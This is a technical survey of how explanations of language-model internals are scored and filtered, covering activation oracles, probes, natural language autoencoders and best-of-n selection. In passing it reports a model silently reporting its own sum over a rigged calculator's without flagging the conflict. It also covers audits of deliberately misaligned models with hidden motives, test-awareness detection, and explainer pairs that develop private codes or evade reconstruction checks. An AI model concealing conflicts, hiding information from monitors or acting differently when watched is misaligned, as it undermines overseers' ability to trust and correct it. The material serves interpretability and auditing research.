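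Agreement between samples is also informative only when the answers are specific enough to contradict each other. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 stretches of a model's reasoning, on subjects from geometry to logic puzzles. A Claude Opus grader classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. The answer "the model is unsure about a step in the calculation", for example, would fit almost any of these transcripts. Twenty samples could easily agree on it, and the filter would then show the auditor an explanation that scores 100% but that nobody can check.

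Pushing for detail can also lead the oracle to invent things. When the target model was working on a problem about circular arrangements, the oracle mentioned the letters of the word BANANA, which had nothing to do with the problem. A filter based on agreement between samples might well catch an invention like this if the other samples invent something else, so it is probably better at removing random details than at removing vagueness.

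Better training reduces both problems somewhat. Bauer and colleagues' changes, mainly a new set of training conversations, raised a score for avoiding hallucination from 69% to 85%. Specificity, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.08 to 0.21, a clear improvement, but many answers were still generic.

### Agreement and hedging in free-text justifications

A justification of several sentences is harder to score than a secret word, because its probability mostly reflects how natural the wording is. In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write explanations for correct and incorrect answers to questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The average log-probability per token was slightly higher for explanations of correct answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that the score was of little use.

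Their alternative was an early attempt to combine explanations by quality. The model writes $N$ explanations $e_n$ for a question $q$. A second prompt asks whether each explanation follows logically from the question, and the probability of a positive reply becomes its weight $\rho_n$. The confidence in an answer $a$ is then the weighted average of the probabilities that the model gives to $a$ after reading each explanation:

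$$\hat p(a\mid q)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\rho_n}{\sum_{m}\rho_m}\;p(a\mid q,e_n)$$

With five explanations per question, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.86 on five multiple-choice tests with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.80 for plain agreement. On GPT-3.5 the gain was only about 0.01. When Becker and Soatto gave every explanation the same weight on GPT-3.5, the average AUROC fell only from 0.811 to 0.805, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging probabilities instead of counting answers.

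The score also concerns the answer rather than how the model reached it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 follows from the question and leads to the right sum, so it would get a high weight despite being unfaithful. Agreement between justifications generally has the same problem. If a model describes the schoolbook method every time, its justifications agree perfectly, but that agreement doesn't show how the model added the numbers.

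Agreement can be measured sentence by sentence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample $K$ further responses $R_k$ and have a language model judge whether each one contradicts a given sentence $s$:

$$c(s)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[R_k\text{ contradicts }s]$$

This way, one bad sentence doesn't disqualify a whole explanation. But a sentence also gets a perfect score when the other responses don't mention its subject. In the earlier example, a description named a historical chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Other descriptions that never mentioned the chronicle wouldn't contradict it, so the invented detail would score 100%. A stricter rule could require other responses to support each sentence, but it might remove correct details that only one response includes.

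Liu and Cohan used this measure to study hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average agreement score of the sentences in which a model used each hedge. A model could use a hedge differently from people as long as it did so consistently. Within one dataset, the average predicted the agreement scores of new sentences reasonably well, with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

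Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders was 0.88 when unhedged sentences counted as a category and 0.27 when they didn't. So the presence of a hedge may be useful to a filter, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" is hard to interpret. These results compare hedges with agreement rather than with the truth, so any problems with the agreement measure affect them too.

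### Written and internal confidence

Written confidence could be poor because a model has no information about its own errors, or because it has that information but doesn't express it in the text. Two studies from 2026 support the second explanation, at least for open models whose activations researchers can inspect.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a worked maths solution would reach the right answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained it on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples, 0.68 for token probability and 0.67 for the model's written confidence.

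A reader would have had almost no warning that a solution was wrong. The model rated wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.87 for correct ones, and both contained almost no hedging language. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the written rating was at least 4 while the probe indicated a probable error.

The 0.95 is close to a best case. On four other models, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. Some of its success probably comes from recognizing difficult problems, since the difference between right and wrong solutions was smaller when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Unlike agreement or token probability, a probe needs labeled examples and access to the model's activations. Still, the result shows that a model's activations can contain information about an error that is missing from its text.

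Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked at where the two kinds of confidence sit inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence that it writes. In Qwen2.5-7B, both predictions worked, but the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the space of activations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. (Perpendicular directions can still produce correlated scores if the activations themselves are unevenly spread, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

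They also found that the timing of the confidence question matters. In a related comparison, they computed two directions in the model's activations, one from the difference between high- and low-confidence cases and the other from the difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the two directions were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the similarity was negative in every layer, reaching −0.63. The two extremes come from different layers, so the size of the difference between them is hard to interpret. Anyone who uses a written confidence rating has some reason to ask for it in a separate run.

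Miao and Ungar then estimated the model's accuracy from its activations and added a vector to them to push its written confidence toward that estimate. They report a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration. The same experiments also show how loosely written confidence is tied to anything else. One Llama model's average confidence on a general-knowledge test ranged from 19% to 88%, depending on the strength of the added vector.

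The written confidence number fails on activation oracles in much the same way. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to the training of chat models, which pushes them toward confident replies whatever the question. Larger models may still do this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and the models it covers include recent reasoning models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

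### When the samples share a mistake

Agreement is the most dependable of the scores that need neither labels nor a list, but it measures how consistently a model gives an answer. As the number of samples grows, the agreement score approaches the probability that the model gives to its favorite answer:

$$c_{\text{agree}}\;\longrightarrow\;\max_a\,p(a)\qquad\text{as }k\to\infty$$

If an oracle assigns 90% of its probability to a wrong word, about 18 of 20 samples will give that word, as will about 1,800 of 2,000. More samples make the estimate of $p(a)$ more precise but add no evidence that $a$ is true, because they all come from the same model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about widely memorized misconceptions, which a model can repeat consistently and confidently, and concludes that agreement within one model is weaker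 evidence than agreement with a well-sourced outside record.

A filter removes errors that vary from sample to sample and keeps those that recur, so the confident errors an auditor sees are disproportionately the model's systematic ones.

Jakkli and colleagues found a likely example. They gave a model arithmetic problems and had an oracle predict each answer from activations recorded before the model wrote anything. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. They did not measure agreement, and they note that the right number might have been high on the oracle's list of alternatives. But an oracle that keeps giving the same few numbers regardless of the activations could pass an agreement filter.

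An oracle can also give consistent answers because it is drawing on its own knowledge instead of the activations. It is a capable language model, usually a modified copy of the one it examines. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), found that the oracle relied mainly on this knowledge when asked about topics that Chinese models censor. On some of these questions, it did better without any activations.

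Disturbing the oracle between samples doesn't reliably stop it from repeating the same mistake. Torrielli and colleagues varied the strength of the injected activations, reasoning that a correct reading should stay the same under small changes. Agreement across five strengths had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76 on three oracles and was at chance on Gemma-2-9B. It did worse than ordinary sampling on all four. They also tried a more elaborate sampling method that favors high-probability answers. At its strongest setting, all ten runs ended on the same answer, whether it was right or wrong.

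Training an oracle from a copy of the model it examines creates a particular problem for audits. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* tested oracles trained from models with a deliberately implanted quirk, as an auditor would have to do if no clean earlier version existed. The oracles rarely identified the quirk. If such an oracle reports nothing unusual in all 20 samples, the agreement score is 100%, but the auditor has learned very little about whether the quirk is there.

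## Checking an explanation against the model it describes

An evaluator can use an explanation to infer something about the examined model, then check the inference against the model itself. This can catch a mistake that the explainer makes every time, which repeated sampling can't. The table lists four tests that make this kind of check more or less directly.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Output | Main failure |
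|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Description of a neuron or feature | Predict its activity on new text from the description | Match between predicted and real activity | Trivial patterns score well |
| Removal | Feature scores for one case | Replace the highest-scored inputs and rerun the model | Change in the model's output | The altered case may be unrealistic |
| Small changes | An explainer and one case | Alter the case slightly and explain it again | Similarity of the two explanations | An explainer can be consistently wrong |
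| Reconstruction | Text describing an activation | Rebuild the activation from the text | Distance from the real activation | False details can pass |

### Predicting activity from a description

A neuron is a single unit of a network whose activity changes as the model reads. Researchers also describe features, which here means patterns of activity across many neurons, not parts of the input. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to the names of vehicles should be able to predict high activity on "truck" and low activity on "Tuesday".

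Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned this idea into a score in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages marked with the activity of a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the activity $\hat s_t$ at each token of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation with the real activity $s_t$:

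$$\text{score}=\text{corr}(s_t,\hat s_t)$$

Most descriptions scored poorly. Predicting activity token by token also takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) used simpler questions, such as whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage.

A description can score well without revealing anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied this kind of scoring to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Descriptions of their features scored about as well as descriptions of features in trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network reacts differently to different tokens, so "active on the word 'the'" can accurately describe one of its features. Anyone who ranks descriptions by this score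 should probably compare them with descriptions from a random network first.

The score also depends on the test passages. If a neuron responds to both vehicles and legal boilerplate, the label "vehicle" will still score high when the passages contain no contracts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that labels can stop working when the data change. Predicting when a neuron is active also doesn't show what the neuron does. Dingeto notes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) that earlier tests that intervened on neurons found many errors in their descriptions and little causal effect.

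### Removing the inputs that matter

To test feature scores, an evaluator can replace the highest-scored inputs with neutral values and run the model again. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for a case $x$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the same case with the inputs in $S$ replaced, the test measures

$$\text{drop}(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

Suppose a loan model gives an applicant an 80% probability of refusal, and the feature scores rank her low income as the most important factor. Replacing her income with an average one lowers the probability to 35%, a drop of 45 percentage points. If replacing a randomly chosen entry usually lowers it by only about five points, the larger drop is meaningful evidence that the scores are right about income.

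The altered applicant may be impossible in real life, with an average income and the tax bill of a much poorer person. The model's output for that applicant may not show much about how it treats real ones. Redundant inputs can also hide an input's importance. If the model can infer income from the tax bill, replacing income alone barely changes the output, so income wrongly appears not to matter.

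Replacing a word can still rule out a plausible explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. They changed the word "vodka" in the message, which looked like an obvious trigger, to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations had also referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

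### Repeating the explanation under small changes

A stability test changes the case slightly and explains it again, whereas the agreement score uses repeated explanations of the same case. If an applicant's income rises by ten dollars and the model's output barely changes, the order of the feature scores should barely change too. If the order changes more than that, at least one of the two explanations is suspect, unless the applicant was close to a point where the model actually starts to weigh the features differently.

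Stability tests are better at identifying bad explanations than at confirming good ones. An explainer that ranks income first for every applicant is perfectly stable but may be wrong about most of them. Raters can also easily mistake stability for faithfulness, as GPT-5.4 may have done in the ratings described earlier. To avoid relying on stability alone, a rejector can also use removal tests as inputs.

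### Reconstructing an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their tool for describing activations a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two models that both start as copies of the examined model. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the earlier layers of its copy, reads the description and outputs a list of numbers $\text{AR}(z)$. Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between this list and the original:

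$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2,\qquad z\sim\text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To avoid this, the researchers first train both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that the examined model had read. They prompt Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. During the main training, they penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point.

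The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the error from guessing $\bar h$ is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

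The descriptions seem to capture something the model uses. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and changed the other rhyme words to match. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. A second experiment is more convincing, because adding a vector that contains "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. In the second experiment, the model had been giving even numbers, which its instructions rewarded, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made it give odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear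 when the researchers used the public version of the model.

NLAs can also help with audits. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

### How often the claims are false

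Researchers call the invented details in these descriptions confabulations. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. To measure how common confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the text that Opus 4.6 had read. About 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims naming entities and 24% of claims giving other details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

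The figures are worse for smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judge saw only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options. In a separate check, the judge saw the text and labeled each claim in the description.

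| Examined model | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very informative as a whole even though most of its claims are unsupported. The last column may overstate the errors somewhat, because a correct claim about a word the model plans to write could count as unsupported if the word isn't in the text yet.

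More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The results may differ because the models and judges were different, but neither supports using FVE as a measure of truth.

A different reward favors descriptions that help another network recover the activation from noisy copies. Compared with ordinary training, training with it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B. That is a substantial improvement, but most claims were still unreliable.

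### Recurrence as a selection rule

A model's activations at neighboring tokens share much of their content, so one way to check a description is to see whether its claims recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

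This suggests a simple filter. For a claim $c$ in the final description, let $z_{-1},\dots,z_{-9}$ be the descriptions at the nine preceding tokens:

$$r(c)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\mathbf{1}[c\text{ appears in }z_{-j}]$$

The filter shows a claim only if $r(c)$ reaches a threshold. In the passage on Korean history, "the text concerns Joseon dynasty records" might appear in eight of the nine earlier descriptions, and the name of the invented chronicle in only one. A threshold of one half would then keep the claim about Joseon records and remove the invented chronicle. These counts are hypothetical. The researchers use recurrence as a rule of thumb rather than a calibrated score.

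Broad themes are probably more likely than specific names both to recur and to be true, which may explain part of the effect. A recurrence filter could then mostly be selecting vague claims. The same verbalizer also writes all ten descriptions, so it may repeat the same mistakes across them.

The filter can also remove what an auditor is looking for. In one case, Opus 4.6 had worked out that a sum was 491, but a rigged calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer, but not at earlier tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models that conceal a word and found the word in descriptions at only 14% to 27% of positions. If the mentions are spread evenly, a threshold of one half would usually hide a correct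 answer.

### Claims about what a model believes

Claims about the text are easy to check, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this indirectly by studying whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as suspicious if any description indicated suspicion. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

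Counting a single mention makes false alarms more likely than requiring mentions to recur. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated suspicion, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious. The method flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions in a control set, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

The measured suspicion tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It rose or fell as expected when they added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that these experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that only reflects artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way when the prompts changed. The vector experiment partly avoids this objection because it didn't change the prompts, but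 adding a vector for "this is a test" could make the descriptions mention tests even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't certify each claim

Reconstruction can show which activation a description belongs to without showing whether the description's details are right. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of several competing descriptions, and the description that produced the closest match to the real activation won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the competitors were copies of that description with one claim changed, it won 60% of the time. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%, so this may be no better than guessing.

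The reason is mostly scale. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of another conversation increased it by about 24.

The experiment counts the NLA's own description as the true one, which is questionable because many of the NLA's claims are false. Some edits probably replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases there was no reason to expect either version to give a better reconstruction. The 60% figure may therefore underestimate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones.

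Dingeto tested individual claims more directly. A language model flips one claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative, such as another name or place, and the reconstructor scores both versions:

$$\Delta(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z\text{ with }c\text{ flipped})$$

The reconstruction score $\tilde r$ is 0 for mismatched activations and 1 for a perfect match. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a small threshold. Descriptions from the same Qwen NLA scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims passed this test. The test misses many grounded claims. In a related check, a similar method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Scaling up the 2% to correct for a miss rate like this would still leave more than 90% of specific claims ungrounded.

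The result also depends on edits that leave the surrounding text unchanged. An alternative editing model often rewrote that text too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

An ungrounded claim can still be true, and it is reasonable for a reconstructor to ignore an invented name. But the verbalizer then gets no penalty for inventing it. Dingeto found that the Qwen NLA's score depended mainly on the general meaning of the text. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%.

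A false claim can even help reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on template stories with known facts. One story featured Mia, a forest and a compass, but the description put Mia in a market with a mirror. The description still scored 0.94. Flipping "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while flipping the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The two models had evidently developed a private code in which the wrong words carried information. A filter that ranked claims by how much flipping them lowered the score would have shown "market" and "mirror" before "Mia".

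Codes like this appeared in all five standard runs on the template stories. They largely lost their effect when Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not trained alongside the verbalizer, which suggests that swapping the reconstructor is a practical way to check for them. Evidence of codes in full-sized NLAs is weaker. Paraphrasing or translating descriptions made Anthropic's reconstructions only slightly worse, and Denamganaï got a similar result. But a paraphrase usually keeps names, so these tests could miss a code that uses the wrong name for the right subject. An unreviewed forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports something close to this. About 90% of the specific details in its author's NLA were false, but they carried most of the information used for reconstruction.

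Lek and colleagues cite some quick, unreviewed experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, which illustrate that NLAs with similar reconstruction scores can differ widely in how often their claims are true. One NLA started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, they reconstructed almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. A Claude model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims to be true, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Both experiments used a small dataset, and even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's.

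### Scoring each claim

One way to score a claim is to delete it and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, but the pattern was noisy within individual descriptions. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. It would be even weaker against deliberate deception. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, which avoided about 87% of the penalty that random false words would incur.

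A linear probe can check a claim without using the reconstructor. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, with extra classifiers that kept information about 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. A new probe then estimated whether each word mentioned in a description was in the text. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the same model without the extra classifiers. When the false words were chosen to fool the reconstruction score, the probe still reached 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model performed at chance.

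These figures apply only to the chosen words, since the special training gave no advantage for others. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. A developer would have to decide in advance what an auditor might need to check, and would have to continue the extra training throughout. This could work for a known list of dangerous topics, but it is unlikely to help with a motive that nobody anticipated.

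Scoring each claim separately would let a filter keep the reliable parts of a description. If a description contains ten claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the description has only a 35% chance of being entirely correct. A filter that demands complete accuracy would therefore withhold most such descriptions, along with many true claims. Choosing between whole descriptions achieves little when most claims are false. When Dingeto had an outside judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

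Separating claims also has a drawback, because some claims only make sense together. "The model knows the answer is 491" and "the tool returned 492" are unremarkable individually, but together they point to a concealed conflict. A filter that removed either claim would hide the reason to investigate.

A single score for the whole description keeps such connections but is easy to misread. If the description combines a correct theme with an invented source, the reader would see one reassuring number for both, although the evidence supports only the theme.

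## Choosing among several explanations of the same case

When a reader has time for only one explanation of a case, a system can generate several and show the one that a separate scorer rates highest. Researchers call this best-of-$n$ selection, where $n$ is the number of candidates.

The choice can matter a great deal. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show five descriptions that a language model wrote of the same neuron. One was so vague ("specific terms related to technical information or official documentation") that it would fit thousands of neurons. Another wrongly suggested that the neuron responds to mentions of stability and reliability. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86, while the runner-up scored 0.28 and the other three below 0.1.

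Selection only helps if the candidates differ. Choi and colleagues found that putting more worked examples in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, lowered the score of the selected description. They suspect the descriptions became too similar, although this doesn't explain why extra examples also lowered the score of a single description.

### A scorer trained on human votes

The scorer can be a model that predicts which explanations people will accept. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) built one for explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They gave GPT-3 the correct answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions and to an inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 only had to explain the answers.

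The model wrote five explanations per question, one by always taking the most likely next token and four by random sampling. Three crowd workers accepted or rejected each explanation. On the common-sense questions, all three accepted 46% of the most-likely-token explanations and 25% of the sampled ones. But about 80% of the questions had at least one explanation that all three accepted, so a good scorer could do much better than always choosing the most-likely-token explanation.

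The scorer $s_\theta$ is a smaller language model that reads a question with its answer ($x$) and an explanation ($e$), and outputs the probability that people will accept the explanation. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i\Big[y_i\log s_\theta(x_i,e_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-s_\theta(x_i,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if people accepted explanation $i$ and 0 if they rejected it. The loss is large when the scorer gives a high probability to an explanation that people rejected. About 4,500 explanations per task were enough for training. The table shows how often all three workers accepted the selected explanation.

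| Selection by | Common-sense questions | Inference task |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Scorer that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full scorer | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best available | 82.0% | 52.4% |

Selecting by GPT-3's own probability nearly always gives the explanation built from the most likely token at each step, so the second row is roughly the result without any selection. The full scorer improves on that result by seven or eight percentage points and achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

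The scorer that never sees the question does almost as well as GPT-3's own probability, so acceptability depends partly on the explanation's text alone. Ratings of individual qualities show something similar. None correlated strongly with acceptance, but good grammar had the highest correlation (0.31), followed by support for the answer (0.22), factual accuracy (0.17) and new information (0.05).

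Still, the full scorer rewarded more than good grammar. One question asked where there would be an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the answer was a university campus. GPT-3's most probable explanation said that auditoriums are for lectures but never mentioned a campus, so the scorer chose one that did. In general, when the scorer passed over the most-likely-token explanation, its choice was more acceptable, gave more new information and better supported the answer. On the common-sense questions, however, its choices were also slightly less factual, a statistically significant difference.

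The scorer's choices also appealed to workers whose votes it wasn't trained on. When a new group judged the inference task, they unanimously accepted 35.0% of the scorer's choices, and the best achievable rate also fell, to 46.4%. However, both groups were crowd workers rather than specialists.

These figures don't measure faithfulness. The researchers supplied the answers, so the explanations couldn't describe how GPT-3 had reached them. In another test, GPT-3's explanations were just as good for answers it would not have chosen as for its own. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advised against using its explanations in deployed systems.

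### Critiques and neuron descriptions

A critique explains what is wrong with an answer. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries and to judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" give a helpfulness score:

$$s=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

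The model wrote eight critiques of each summary. The system removed duplicates, sorted the rest by score and showed people the whole list with the scores. People who received this list found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

Readers with the list of critiques might have accepted bad ones, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the list and 27% without it. The summary writers judged about 71% of the critiques valid when readers had the list and 73% when they didn't, so the extra flaws readers found with the list were mostly real.

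This experiment didn't compare a ranked list with a shuffled one, so the critiques may have helped regardless of their order. In a second experiment, which better isolates the effect of selection, the model revised its own summaries either directly or in response to a critique. Critiques improved the revisions only when the researchers picked the one with the highest helpfulness score from several. The results were noisy, and using the same amount of computation to choose among direct revisions may have worked even better.

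Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often recognize a flawed answer even when they didn't write a critique that identified the flaw. They saw no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. Ranking the critiques better doesn't help if none of them identifies the flaw.

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, applied selection on a much larger scale. They described the positive and negative activity of all 458,752 neurons of one type in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately, and kept the best of 25 descriptions for each. Their scorer predicts a neuron's activity from the description, as in the prediction tests covered earlier. It is a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, small enough that scoring millions of candidates is practical.

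The winning description's average score rose quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly. A power law fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. The researchers then trained the explainer on winning descriptions. The best of 50 candidates from the new explainer was about as good as the best of 150 from the old one. This saves a lot of computation, but it also trains the explainer to produce whatever the scorer rates highly.

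The winning descriptions scored 0.61 on new passages, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's descriptions of the same 100 neurons. The comparison somewhat favored the machine, because it wrote 25 descriptions per neuron while the expert wrote roughly three, and because the scorer had been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. With a scorer that had no such training, the gap narrowed to 0.38 versus 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned scorer can pick up patterns that people can't interpret and then give higher scores to less understandable descriptions.

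Scoring by predicted activity can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Predictions based on the description "the word 'stop'" can still correlate highly with the feature's activity, so selection may not favor the more precise description. Choi and colleagues tried to penalize broad descriptions by adding five random passages to the 20 that activated the neuron most. That helps against a description like "technical terms", but few random passages contain the word "stop", so they would rarely show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

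More recent tools such as natural language autoencoders reward good descriptions during training. In Dingeto's experiment, choosing among their finished descriptions removed few false claims, probably because the descriptions shared many of their errors.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A high score can come from a good explanation or from a lucky error in scoring. The winner tends to have benefited from both. Suppose the true quality $q_i$ of each candidate varies around a mean $\mu$, and the score adds an independent error:

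$$s_i=q_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad q_i\sim N(\mu,\sigma_q^2),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$

The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$. Let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score averages

$$\mathbb{E}[s^*]=\mu+m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten candidates, $m_{10}$ is about 1.54. If quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top score averages $1.54\times\sqrt2=2.18$ above the mean. Quality and error each contribute half of the variance in the scores, so on average half of a candidate's lead over the mean comes from quality. TheTOP-scoring candidate's true quality therefore averages 1.09 above the mean.

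| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
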